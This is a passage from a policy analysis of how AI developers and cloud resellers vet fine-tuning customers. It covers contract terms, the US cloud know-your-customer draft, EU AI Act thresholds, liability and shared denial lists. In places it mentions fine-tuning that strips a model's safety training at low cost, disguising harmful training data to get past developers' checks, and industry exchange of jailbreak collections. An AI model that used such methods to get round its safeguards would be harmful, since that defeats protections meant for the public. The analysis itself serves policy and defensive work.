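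These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often refused fine-tuning customers go elsewhere. Ant and ByteDance are huge companies with foreign offices, and thousands of their engineers wanted a popular tool. A firm the size of Kestrel Lane has no separate subsidiary to apply through. Alibaba has little need for a seller's fine-tuning service because it releases its own open-weight models and can train them however it likes.

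A fine-tuning customer would also risk more by hiding its identity than a customer with ordinary access. When a seller closes an ordinary account, the customer can send the same prompts from another one. A customer that had spent months improving a tuned model would lose the model along with the account. It could repeat the training elsewhere only if it had kept the data and found a seller that offered a suitable model.

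How much a second seller's checks would matter depends on why the first seller refused the customer. Screening training data for violence or hate does not show who owns the customer, so one refused because of its ownership could submit harmless examples and pass. A customer refused because it wanted to build something dangerous would have to get its data and its finished model through the second seller's screening, if that seller did any.

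Even if customers who were refused fine-tuning often switched to another seller, cases would be hard to find, because customers have little reason to announce that they were turned down. Reporters learned about Claude's use in China because employees talked and universities published their tenders. A small company that failed a check at OpenAI and quietly opened an Azure account would leave no such record.

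## Who is responsible for a refused customer

Suppose OpenAI declines to verify Kestrel Lane, the invented security firm. A month later Microsoft fine-tunes o4-mini for the firm, and one of the firm's employees uses the tuned model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital's lawyers would want to know who should have stopped the firm after OpenAI turned it away, and who has to pay. But Kestrel Lane might equally be the honest business it appears to be, in which case OpenAI's refusal was a mistake and the firm has a complaint.

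Neither the published contracts nor US or EU law clearly requires anyone to keep a refused customer away from other sellers. Liability for harm falls first on the customer, though a careless seller could also be liable. A wrongly refused applicant can usually do little more than ask the same seller to reconsider.

### What customers agree to on three clouds

A Claude customer on Bedrock accepts Anthropic's licence as well as AWS's terms, and the licence includes Anthropic's limits on countries and ownership. If Anthropic has refused a company because of its Chinese owners, that company breaks the licence by using Claude on Bedrock, even if AWS doesn't notice. Anthropic can't read the company's prompts there or close its AWS account, so it would have to find out about the breach, probably from AWS, and then ask AWS to act.

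OpenAI is further removed from the customers who use its models on Foundry. Microsoft sells the models under its own terms and code of conduct, and has long told customers that OpenAI can't see their prompts, answers or training data. OpenAI's verification covers only access to certain products on its own platform. A firm that fails it therefore doesn't appear to break any published rule by going to Microsoft.

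Claude customers on Google Cloud must follow both Google's rules and Anthropic's. Anthropic can directly investigate customers who have its cyber approval, because they must share their data with Anthropic.

| | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | Claude on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the customer accepts | AWS's terms and Anthropic's licence | Microsoft's terms and code of conduct | Google's terms and Anthropic's |
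| Who can suspend the customer | AWS | Microsoft | Google; Anthropic can withdraw cyber approval |
| What the developer may receive | Some request metadata and classifier metrics, but no prompts | No prompts or training data, by Microsoft's account | Prompts and answers from customers with cyber approval |
| Fine-tuning in December 2026 | Closed to new jobs | Available | Not available |

None of these arrangements publicly requires either company to tell the other when it refuses or removes a customer. The companies' private agreements with each other may include such a requirement.

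Whether a refusal also applies on another cloud depends on the reason for it. Anthropic's ownership rule applies to Claude wherever a customer buys it, while a blurry passport photograph matters only to the seller that asked for the passport. When a developer refuses a customer because of their purpose, the customer can't lawfully pursue that purpose on Bedrock either if it breaks the developer's licence, but the reseller may decide differently if the developer was merely being cautious.

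### The US proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), addressed a problem much like that of the refused AI customer. Hackers rent American servers, use them in attacks, and move to another provider before investigators can trace them. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are.

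The rule would have applied to US companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power, storage and networks. American resellers would also have counted as providers, but they could have adopted the checks of the company whose services they resold. Foreign subsidiaries of US companies would not have counted. The department estimated that the rule could affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The range was wide because the department didn't know how many telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services.

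Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. For a company, it would have needed the names of the beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercised "substantial control" or owned or controlled at least 25% of the business. The provider would then have had to check this information, through documents or other means, until it could form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The department expected the work to take about 20 minutes per customer.

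This ownership test was stricter than Anthropic's. Suppose Kestrel Lane is an American company and one foreign investor controls the fund that owns a third of it. The provider would have had to verify that investor, but a one-third stake is too small to fail Anthropic's 50% test. If the fund had hundreds of small investors, the provider might have had to verify only the fund's manager, or nobody.

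A customer was exempt only if it and all its beneficial owners were US persons, a group that included anyone physically in the United States. Providers therefore had to verify a company registered abroad even if all its owners were American. They didn't have to ask any customer what it wanted the servers for, so a hacker with a genuine passport could have passed verification.

The draft required each provider to decide when to refuse an account to a customer who failed its check, when to allow limited use under closer monitoring, and when to close an account. Each provider also had to report how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified and explain how it would ensure that people who had failed "do not reestablish new accounts". These requirements covered only the provider's own accounts. If a customer failed AWS's check and went to Microsoft, Microsoft would have had to run its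 own check, but AWS wouldn't have had to tell Microsoft anything.

Providers could voluntarily share threat information with one another. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, thought this might include a list of high-risk foreign customers.

Only the government could have shut a customer out of every American provider at once. The Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited or restricted accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services in cyberattacks, or for customers in a whole country. The measure would have lasted up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have had at least 180 days before they had to apply it, so an attacker's accounts could have stayed open during that time.

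The department was strictest about foreign resellers. An American provider could sell through one only if the reseller ran equivalent checks, and the provider had to give the department a copy of the reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller wasn't running the checks, or wasn't making an honest effort to prevent attacks, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If the provider knew the reseller hadn't fixed the problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

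A similar rule for AI models could make a developer responsible for its resellers' vetting. The 2024 draft would have made cloud companies responsible for those who resold their computing services, but it gave no role to a developer such as OpenAI whose models a cloud company sold.

### Whether the proposal covered hosted models and fine-tuning

The draft doesn't mention access to hosted models or fine-tuning services, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions. An infrastructure product had to let the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A customer who sends prompts to GPT-4.1 on Foundry isn't running its own software on Microsoft's machines, so ordinary model access was probably outside the definition. Hosted fine-tuning probably was too, since the customer uploads examples and Microsoft's software does the training. But the boundary wasn't settled. The Bureau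 of Industry and Security called its definition "expansive", included services that the provider partly manages, and asked the public which products belonged in it.

Foreign customers of the big clouds would probably have gone through the identity check anyway. An AWS or Azure account that gives access to models can usually rent servers as well, and the provider would have had to verify the customer before opening the account. OpenAI's own platform sells access to models rather than servers, so a foreign customer there might have escaped the check. The draft would therefore have required more from the resellers than from the developer, whereas today the checks OpenAI publishes require more than Microsoft's.

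A separate part of the draft would have required a cloud provider to notify the department within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have had to identify the customer and its owners, estimate the amount of computation and give the expected start and finish dates, but it would not have stopped the training.

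The department defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning. It is less clear whether a customer who fine-tunes an existing large model is training "a large AI model". The literal wording covers this if the original model already meets the technical conditions. Kestrel Lane's 400 reports could then have triggered a notification if the firm were foreign. But the department hadn't yet set those conditions, and none of its four main examples involves adapting a finished model. In the closest example, an American company trains a model on a foreign customer's behalf.

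Providers couldn't have avoided this duty by deliberately ignoring the facts, because the draft's definition of knowledge included doing so. The i2Coalition, a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. That would have cost providers less, but a customer who lied to OpenAI about its plans could also lie in a certification.

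### What happened to the proposal

Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to take effect in 2024, much as drafted. The trade groups wanted the department to reconsider. i2Coalition signed a joint letter to the Commerce Secretary and filed its comments on 29 April 2024, the last day of the consultation. The timeline from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, has no entries after that day. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025.

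The draft had also lost part of its legal basis by then. It rested on two executive orders, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind the training notifications and the checks by foreign resellers. The ordinary customer checks rest on the other order, from January 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes that order as an instruction to propose "know your customer" requirements, so the department could probably revive this part of the draft without a new order. There is no sign that it has, and as of December 2026 American cloud companies appear to have no duty under either part.

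### When fine-tuning makes the customer a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates models rather than cloud accounts. It places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, broadly the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4.1, and Microsoft probably doesn't become one by reselling it. A customer that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 can also become a provider, but only if it changes the model a great deal.

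Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the customer's fine-tuning used more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the developer trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵.

Customers often don't know how much computation the developer used, so the Commission provides substitute thresholds. For models that the Act classes as having systemic risk, the most capable group, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10²³.

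Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below these figures. If Kestrel Lane's 400 reports average 5,000 tokens each and the training goes through them three times, the job processes 6 million tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) per token. For a model with 200 billion parameters, the job would take 6 × 200 billion × 6 million operations, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸. The firm would have to run about 460,000 such jobs to reach the threshold for a model with systemic risk.

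Almost no customer of a hosted fine-tuning service will therefore become a provider. The EU seems to have intended this. Before the guidelines appeared, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) noted that the EU's AI Office expected the Act to cover very few companies that modify other companies' models. A firm like Kestrel Lane could still have duties under the Act for a product it built with the tuned model.

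The test is weak because it measures how much a customer trains a model but ignores the purpose of the training. Williams and colleagues cite research in which people removed a model's safety training at low cost while keeping most of its abilities. They also report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. A customer could therefore make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the Commission's threshold.

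Most of the responsibility under EU law therefore stays with the original developer. All providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build products on those models, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and that take account of how the developer distributes the model, and it lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a suitable measure. A developer that had signed the code could use this to justify requiring a reseller to vet its customers. But vetting is only one of the measures a developer can choose, and neither the Act nor the code requires developers to tell resellers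 whom they have refused.

### The case for acting through developers

Williams and colleagues argue that governments should regulate the original developers before the customers who modify models. Large developers are relatively few and have the money and expertise to reduce risks, whereas customers are far more numerous. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, though many of them may never have fine-tuned anything. Some developers already monitor customers and limit fine-tuning, so a law could make existing practices compulsory without bringing thousands of small firms under new rules.

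One duty they suggest is to vet customers before letting them modify a model. A developer would have to turn away a customer if there was evidence that it had broken the rules with an earlier modification. They note in a footnote that this would need "a central register of some sort". Developers might also have to watch for training data about chemical or biological weapons and withdraw access from customers who used it. A developer would have to block or further check very large fine-tuning jobs, such as those using more than 10% of the original model's training computation.

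They acknowledge several objections. A regulator with power only over developers couldn't act directly against a customer who made a model dangerous. A company might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was forbidden to do itself, although lawmakers could address this by holding whoever had economic control responsible. Developers might respond by banning fine-tuning altogether or storing far more of their customers' conversations. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service without explaining why, and a legal duty to police customers would give other developers a reason to close theirs.

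It is also uncertain how well developers could do the job. They can't predict everything customers will do with a model, and researchers have shown that a customer can disguise harmful training data to get it past a developer's checks. Rules of this kind would be largely impractical for open-weight models.

Customers who buy through a cloud reseller raise a further difficulty. Williams and colleagues name Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure as sources of models, but leave how to regulate such companies to later research. Their proposals work best where the developer can monitor the fine-tuning and withdraw access, as OpenAI can on its own platform. On Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft holds the training data and controls the account. If the law had required only OpenAI to vet fine-tuning customers, some customers OpenAI refused could have gone to Microsoft.

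Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to impose the same checks on their resellers, as the Commerce Department proposed for foreign resellers of cloud services. A developer would then have to stop supplying any reseller that didn't comply. A large cloud company can credibly threaten to cut off a small foreign reseller, but OpenAI would find it much harder to threaten Microsoft. A regulator could instead place the duty directly on whichever company runs the fine-tuning.

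Williams and colleagues would extend the rules to customers only if voluntary guidance and duties on developers proved insufficient, and then only to customers who had knowingly made a model's safeguards significantly weaker or had other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk. Those customers would have to register with a regulator and show that the modified model was safe enough. This would cover a small fine-tuning job designed to remove refusals, which the Commission's one-third test would miss. But customers would have to judge for themselves whether the rules applied to them, so a dishonest customer could avoid registering.

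### Who pays for the harm

If Kestrel Lane's employee broke into the hospital's network, he would be committing a crime, and the hospital could sue him and the firm. A firm with twelve employees might not be able to pay, so the hospital's lawyers would probably consider suing Microsoft and OpenAI as well.

Williams and colleagues explain that negligence law, which generally requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to harm others, could apply to both a model's developer and a customer who modifies it. A contract between the two can decide who bears the cost. Williams and colleagues don't discuss resellers or refused customers, but a court might apply the same principle to the hospital's claim.

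Microsoft trained the model, tested it and kept it running, so the court would ask whether its checks were reasonable. Much would depend on what Microsoft knew. If OpenAI had warned it about the firm's owners and it had gone ahead without asking questions, Microsoft would be in a weaker position than if it had heard nothing. This gives sellers a reason to avoid learning about each other's refusals, unless the law also penalises them for failing to ask.

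OpenAI could reply that it had refused the customer. The hospital might argue that OpenAI should also have warned Microsoft, but nothing in the published contracts required a warning, and the Commerce Department's proposal wouldn't have either. The hospital could also claim that o4-mini was unsafe when OpenAI supplied it, but that claim would have little to do with the refusal.

Any such claim would be hard to prove. Williams and colleagues note that developers know much more about their models than the people who suffer harm do. In the hospital's case, Microsoft would have the training data and usage logs, while OpenAI would have the record of the refusal. One possible reform is to presume that a company was responsible, which would make it easier for victims to win.

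Courts also have little past experience to guide them. Williams and colleagues found that confirmed cases of harm from a modified model were "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to show that the modification caused the harm.

The Commerce Department's proposal wouldn't have helped the hospital recover its losses. Cloud companies that failed to run their checks would have faced fines of up to $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, but the money would have gone to the government. Anyone who broke the rules wilfully could also have gone to prison.

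### What a wrongly refused applicant can do

If Kestrel Lane is honest, it has few options. Companies can generally choose their customers, and the AI Act gives nobody a right to buy access to a model, so the firm depends on whatever procedure the seller offers.

OpenAI allows some retries and appeals but doesn't explain its decisions, and Microsoft doesn't publish its criteria for GPT-5 fine-tuning, so a refused applicant may not know what to change. Anthropic lets cyber applicants reapply after a week, but only for ordinary access.

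Customers get better explanations when their training data fails a safety check, because both companies name the categories of harm involved. By contrast, if Kestrel Lane's ownership had worried OpenAI, the firm might never have found out which document would have resolved the concern.

The Commerce Department considered customers who failed a check by mistake. Its proposal required each cloud company's procedures to describe measures such as "redress for customers whose identification could not be verified". The companies could design these measures themselves. The department set no deadline for a reply, didn't require the companies to give reasons, and offered customers no appeal to the government. By contrast, a cloud company facing a fine would have received a written explanation and 30 days to contest it, and the Secretary would then have had 30 days to decide.

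EU data protection law may help in some cases. It gives individuals certain rights to challenge important, fully automated decisions about them, including a right to human review. If OpenAI's software rejected the passport of Kestrel Lane's director, she might be able to use this right. But OpenAI would have refused fine-tuning to her company, not to her, and it is doubtful that a court would consider the effect on her serious enough for the right to apply.

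Sellers have a good reason to withhold some explanations. If OpenAI told applicants exactly which sign had made it suspect distillation, dishonest ones would know what to hide next time. This doesn't justify silence about a blurry photograph or a missing company record. A seller could tell applicants whether they had failed on identity, ownership or purpose without revealing how it detected the problem, and have an employee review new evidence.

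For now, Kestrel Lane's most practical remedy is to apply to another seller, which is also what a dishonest applicant would do. If sellers began to honour each other's refusals, an honest firm would lose that option and would need a proper way to appeal.

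## Shared lists of refused customers

If OpenAI refused to fine-tune a model for Kestrel Lane, the invented security firm, Microsoft wouldn't find out, as far as the two companies have disclosed. It could find out from a denial list, a record of refused or removed customers that other sellers can consult. No AI developer or cloud reseller has announced such a list, for fine-tuning or for ordinary access. Mastercard, Cifas (a UK fraud-prevention body) and the Tech Coalition (a group of internet companies) run comparable systems in other industries, but none of them tries to record every refusal.

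### How a list would handle one refusal

Suppose that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and Google shared a denial list, and that OpenAI refused Kestrel Lane because a risk screening found something worrying about the foreign fund that owns a third of the firm. OpenAI would add the firm automatically if the sellers had agreed to record every refusal. If they had agreed to record only misuse, a worry about a shareholder wouldn't count, and OpenAI would need evidence such as a forged company document or logs of an attack on a stranger's network.

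The entry would have to identify the firm well enough for Microsoft to recognise it. Names are unreliable because companies change them and spell them in different ways. A registration number is better, but a dishonest owner can register a new company, so the sellers might also record directors, owners, payment cards and cloud account numbers. Each extra identifier would help sellers recognise more refused customers who try again, but would also flag more unrelated companies. If an accountant sat on the boards of forty small companies, the refusal of one could bring the other thirty-nine under suspicion.

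Sellers could match customers without sharing their names by comparing hashes. A hash is a string of characters computed from data. The same data always produces the same string, but it is hard to recover the data from the string. OpenAI could upload a hash of Kestrel Lane's registration number, and Microsoft could hash each new applicant's number and look for a match. But company numbers are public, so a seller could hash every number in the register and identify every company on the list. An independent operator could make this harder by keeping the hashes itself, answering one query at a time and auditing sellers that asked about companies that had never applied to them.

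The shared list's entry for Kestrel Lane should also say which service OpenAI refused and whether the problem was identity, ownership, purpose or misuse. If the entry contained only the name, Microsoft might deny Kestrel Lane ordinary access as well as fine-tuning, even though OpenAI had refused only fine-tuning.

How long an entry should last also depends on the reason for it. An entry about a blurry passport photograph should end when the firm supplies a clear one, and an entry about the fund should end if the fund sells its stake. An entry for proven misuse could stay on the list for years. Corrections are harder to arrange, because OpenAI holds the evidence but has little commercial reason to spend time on a company it has turned away. The operator could delete any disputed entry that OpenAI failed to defend within, say, a month.

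### Ten thousand applicants

The numbers in this example are invented because sellers don't publish their error rates. Of 10,000 organisations that apply for fine-tuning, 100 are malicious and 9,900 are legitimate. Three sellers offer fine-tuning, and each refuses 90% of malicious applicants and 2% of legitimate ones. They decide independently, so a refusal by one doesn't make a refusal by the next more likely.

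Without a list, refused applicants try the next seller. The chance that all three refuse a malicious applicant is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so about 27 malicious applicants obtain fine-tuning, compared with the 10 that a single seller would admit. Trying again also helps legitimate applicants. The chance that all three refuse one is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, so probably none of the 9,900 ends up without a seller.

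If the first refusal binds every seller, only 10 malicious applicants get in. But the sellers also refuse 2% of the legitimate applicants at the first attempt, and these 198 can no longer buy from anyone else. Only 90 of the 288 applicants on the list, or 31%, are malicious. Compared with having no list, the sellers keep out 17 more malicious applicants and 198 more legitimate ones, or about 12 legitimate applicants for each malicious one.

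These proportions depend heavily on how many applicants are malicious. If 1,000 applicants were malicious instead of 100, the list would contain 900 malicious applicants and 180 honest ones, so five in six entries would be correct. A list of every refusal is therefore easier to justify for a service that attracts many attackers.

In practice, sellers' decisions probably wouldn't be independent, because sellers might buy identity checks from the same firm or distrust the same kinds of customer. The middle row of the table assumes that half the applicants in each group would get the same answer from every seller, and that sellers would decide independently on the rest.

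| How sellers decide | Malicious admitted without a list | Malicious admitted if first refusal binds | Honest shut out without a list | Honest shut out if first refusal binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27 | 10 | Fewer than 1 | 198 |
| Same answer for half of applicants | 19 | 10 | 99 | 198 |
| Same answer for all applicants | 10 | 10 | 198 | 198 |

A shared list changes nothing when sellers always agree, because every seller would refuse the same applicants without it. If sellers agree on half of the applicants, the list does half as much good and half as much damage.

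The pattern of refusals may also differ between honest and malicious applicants. Suppose sellers refuse honest customers mostly because of bad photographs and software faults, which are matters of luck, while each forger fools either every seller or none, depending on skill. A binding list would then keep out no extra malicious applicants and would still exclude nearly 200 honest ones. If luck decided the malicious cases instead, and every seller refused the same honest firms, the list would cut malicious admissions from 27 to 10 without excluding any more honest applicants. Sellers would have to study the reasons for their refusals to tell which situation they were in.

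Malicious applicants may also learn from each refusal, which strengthens the case for a shared list. If their chance of approval rose from 10% at the first seller to 20% at the second and 30% at the third, about 50 of the 100 would be approved by one of the three.

### Listing only confirmed misuse

A narrower list would keep out fewer malicious applicants but shut out far fewer honest ones. Suppose each seller can show deceit or attempted misuse by a third of the malicious applicants it refuses, and wrongly reaches the same conclusion about 1% of the honest ones it refuses. Only these applicants go on the list, and every seller turns them away. If sellers otherwise decide independently, about 20 malicious applicants get in, seven or eight fewer than with no list, and two honest firms are shut out. That is a much better trade-off than the broader list, which keeps out 17 malicious applicants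 and shuts out 198 honest ones.

The narrow list could also include customers that a seller had approved and later removed for misuse. The evidence about them would usually be better, since the seller would have logs of what they did. But the seller would have that evidence only after the misuse had begun, and a first-time offender wouldn't be on the list.

Sellers would have to agree on what counts as confirmed misuse in fine-tuning. A failed data scan shouldn't be enough, because Kestrel Lane's reports could fail one for quoting an extortionist's threats. A tuned model that gives harmful answers is also weak evidence against the customer, since ordinary training data can make a model less safe. The evidence would be stronger if a customer claimed to be building a tax assistant but uploaded thousands of examples of a model agreeing to write ransomware.

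### Who gets listed in other industries

Mastercard's list, MATCH (Member Alert to Control High-Risk Merchants), covers merchants, or businesses that accept card payments, that have lost an account. A business that only failed an application wouldn't qualify. According to *Terminated merchant files*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, an acquirer (the bank that handles a merchant's card payments) must review every account it closes. If the case fits one of 11 reason codes, the acquirer must add the merchant to the list within one business day. The reasons include fraud, serious rule violations and too many chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute.

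MidMetrics, a payments vendor, says the most common reason for a MATCH listing is excessive chargebacks, usually more than 1% of transactions or 100 a month. An acquirer can decide such cases by counting. Misuse of an AI model is harder to measure, so two sellers could look at the same logs and disagree about whether to list the customer. There seems to be no official public count of the merchants on MATCH.

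Cifas runs the National Fraud Database for its members, which include banks and other lenders. Unlike MATCH, the database can include people who never became customers. Cifas' *Information for consumers* explains that members share details of fraudulent applications, false insurance claims and misused accounts. Members may share names, addresses, dates of birth, document details and device IP addresses to identify people.

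However, a refusal alone doesn't justify an entry. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* sets a four-part standard of proof. Among other things, the member must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, its evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous", and the conduct must fit a defined type of case.

Cifas members can send weaker information to a separate Intelligence Service, but they must make a proper entry when they have enough evidence for one. AI sellers could divide their information the same way. Their investigators could read reports of suspicious customers, while the software that approves new accounts could access only confirmed cases.

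The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme helps companies find online child sexual exploitation and abuse. Companies exchange "signals", which are clues that each recipient can investigate on its own platform. The coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counted 31 enrolled companies, including three financial institutions, and 983,602 signals shared that year. Most were web addresses (574,702) or hashes (369,230). Less than 1% (6,941) were account information, the closest equivalent to a name on a denial list.

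These signals led companies to act against 31,504 accounts in 2025, in addition to removing or blocking content. That is far more than the number of account signals, so many investigations probably began with a shared link or hash. The 2024 total was higher, at 102,082 accounts, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. These totals don't measure how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people.

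Fine-tuning sellers could borrow the idea of sharing hashes of harmful material instead of customers' names. If OpenAI confirmed that a training file taught a model to write ransomware, it could share a hash of each example, and Microsoft could recognise the examples even if a new company submitted them. A customer could defeat an exact hash by changing one word, so the sellers would need a method that also recognised similar text. They would have to check the examples before sharing their hashes, or a false alarm about Kestrel Lane's quoted threats would spread to the other sellers.

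### Mistakes and who corrects them

A merchant stays on Mastercard's list for five years, and only the acquirer that listed it can request a correction or removal. A merchant that has fallen out with its bank therefore depends on that bank to clear its name. MidMetrics claims that Habitat for Humanity was once listed because criminals had used its merchant ID to process payments. This is weak evidence because MidMetrics gives no date or source, but the same thing could easily happen to an AI customer. Someone who stole Kestrel Lane's API key, the code its programs use to reach a model, could misuse the firm's tuned model, and the logs would show the firm's name.

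Cifas entries can last six years. Mondaq's *Cifas markers and how to challenge them* advises anyone who disputes an entry to first approach the member that made it, because Cifas offers no straightforward remedy. Consumers can then take complaints about financial firms to the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service.

The ombudsman checks whether the firm had good enough evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 3619227*, a woman complained that an entry by the bank Halifax had stopped her getting credit elsewhere. The ombudsman noted that a member doesn't need proof of fraud or a criminal conviction to make an entry, and agreed with an investigator's finding, which she had disputed. In the Service's *DRN 5951161*, a man described the effect of an entry on his family. The ombudsman provisionally decided that the lender had met the standard of evidence and that the entry should remain for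 the full six years.

The two complaints show that one firm's Cifas entry can have serious effects at other firms, though they are too few to show how often members make mistakes. They also show that an independent ombudsman can review the evidence behind an entry, which AI customers have no equivalent for.

BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that several platforms might wrongly cut off the same user. It thought mistakes could become more likely as signals passed between companies and lost their context, but it didn't measure an error rate. Companies should therefore make their own checks before acting on a signal, and the programme doesn't oblige them to act at all. But BSR also warned that laws might push companies to act automatically on every signal they received. It recommended quality checks, feedback on signals and possibly outside audits.

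BSR also observed that bad actors tend to move to smaller platforms, which have fewer people to deal with them. A small company selling fine-tuning would have a similar problem. It would gain the most from a shared list, but because it has few investigators, it would also be the most tempted to refuse everyone listed without checking.

### What AI developers already share

AI companies' nearest equivalent to a shared list is an agreement to share information about risks from advanced models, signed in March 2025 by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They therefore include the companies behind the three biggest clouds and the developers whose models those companies sell.

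The agreement covers weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities and "threats", meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Information about threats can include "potential threat actors", and members may use it for "threat actor profiling", which appears to allow them to name a customer. A customer who secretly trained a model to ignore its safeguards might count as a threat actor, but a firm refused because of a blurry passport photograph wouldn't. The Forum doesn't describe any register of refused customers or say whether members have exchanged the names of fine-tuning customers.

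The reported results of the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing are mostly technical. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and information about security flaws. The Forum also planned to try sharing with AI companies that are not members.

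Even if one member named a customer, the warning might not reach the people who approve cloud accounts. The Forum says it brings together the teams that build technical solutions, so unless Amazon passed the information on internally, a researcher there could learn about a threat while Bedrock's sign-up process stayed the same.

Members' work on distillation has come closer to identifying customers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation and identify those responsible. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The newspaper's unnamed sources said uncertainty about competition law was limiting what the companies shared.

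Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that all six members had joined the agreement, and asked for clearer guidance on what they could legally share. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes him as saying that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". A list of distillers to refuse would be one way to counter it, so members apparently hadn't discussed such a list through the Forum.

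### The risk of a boycott

US competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, but an agreement among competitors to refuse one may be illegal. A shared list that required every company to refuse a customer once one of them had would look very much like such an agreement. Kestrel Lane could argue that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had conspired to keep it out of the market.

A list that leaves each seller free to decide is easier to defend. According to Justia, cement manufacturers in a 1925 case had sent their trade association monthly reports on customers with overdue payments. The U.S. Supreme Court found that collecting and circulating trade information was not unlawful in itself, and the government hadn't shown any other joint action. The manufacturers hadn't agreed to stop selling to the late payers, according to Quimbee's *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v.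 United States*.

The type of information shared also matters. In a later case, cardboard container companies had exchanged the prices they charged identified customers. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished this from the cement case, where the manufacturers had been trying to protect themselves. A denial list should therefore leave out what a customer paid and how much it planned to buy.

The list might be almost as useful if each seller decides for itself whom to refuse. In the example of 10,000 applicants, suppose the second and third sellers investigate anyone on a list of all refusals more closely. They would then refuse 95% of the malicious applicants on it and, because they are more suspicious, 5% of the honest ones. About 19 malicious applicants would get in, compared with 27 without a list, and probably no honest applicant would be refused by every seller. This depends on sellers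 investigating. If they refused everyone on the list to save time, the 198 honest applicants would be shut out again, and a court might suspect an unspoken agreement between the sellers.

A shared list could still reveal too much to competitors about each other's business. In 2014 the Department of Justice said that companies could share information about cyber threats without harming competition if they had proper safeguards. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal article, notes that this policy concerned technical data rather than sensitive information about prices, costs or customers. The policy therefore gives only limited reassurance about a list of customers' names. An independent operator that revealed an entry only when that customer applied elsewhere would reduce the problem, because Microsoft, for example, couldn't browse the list for customers OpenAI had refused.

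US officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption from competition law to cooperate on safety. The current head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the department can review a proposed arrangement in advance. According to Just Security's article, however, such reviews often take months, and official guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits. One such suit, reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit isn't about customer vetting, but it is unlikely to encourage the companies' lawyers to approve a shared list.

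Refused customers may sue too. Justia's *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc* (2011) describes a claim on behalf of a bankrupt clothing retailer after several finance companies declined to give it credit. Sellers would have to pay to defend a case like this even if they won.

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would give sellers some protection when they cooperate against certain serious risks, including help with biological or cyber weapons and distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill could protect a warning about a customer who was fine-tuning a model to attack power stations, but probably not a list of every failed identity check. The Just Security article on the bill isn't a neutral source on the need for it, because its writers support the bill and had developed an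 earlier proposal on the subject.

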